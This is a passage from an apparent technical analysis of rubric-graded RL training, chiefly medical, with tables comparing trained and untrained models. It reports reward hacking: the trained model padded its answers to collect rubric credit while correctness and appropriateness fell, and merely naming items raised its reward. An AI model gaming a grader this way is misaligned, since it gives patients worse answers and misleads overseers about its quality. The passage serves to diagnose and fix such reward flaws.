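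### When the grader passes but the rubric is incomplete

An ablation test checks how a grader applies the criteria in its rubric. If the rubric omits something important, even a grader that applies every criterion correctly will reward answers that lack it.

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B shows how much this can matter. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

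| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The model learned to include more, and its answers nearly tripled in length. The team describes the imbalance in weight as a likely but unproven cause.

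The judges without the rubric still had a prompt that defined the qualities to rate and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Physicians might have weighed completeness differently, but the team did not ask them to compare the answers.

The pattern also varies by field. In blind comparisons from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two graders preferred the untrained model in medicine, choosing it in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided consistently. In science, one grader chose it in 1% of such pairs and the other in 90%. Both strongly preferred the trained model in creative and general writing.

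That paper also disputes the cause. It attributes much of the damage to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by collecting easy criteria. The team scored its medical models on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation (coverage) and on the physician-written criteria that it had kept out of training (appropriateness):

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
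|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion about staying on the question | 33.7 | 34.2 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so how verdicts are combined matters. Adding one missing criterion to the weighted sum recovered almost as much, 8.2 points, which supports the view that the rubric omitted something. The added criterion resembles the ones used for evaluation, so this gain may partly come from training on what the evaluation measures. None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level.

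Grouping turns several simple criteria into one compound criterion, and the most common grading error in the earlier classification was accepting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. To measure this problem, a developer who groups criteria should ablate each member separately and check that the verdict on the whole group flips.

Edits can also expose gaps in the rubric before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, both smaller than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

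The change in the total reward doesn't show why deleting the advice lowered it so little. The rubric may have given the advice too little weight, or the grader may have kept crediting advice that was no longer there. If the verdict on the matching criterion changes from met to unmet, the weights need attention, and if it stays at met, the grader or the criterion's wording does. No criterion forbade the needless test, so the only remedy there is to add one that does.
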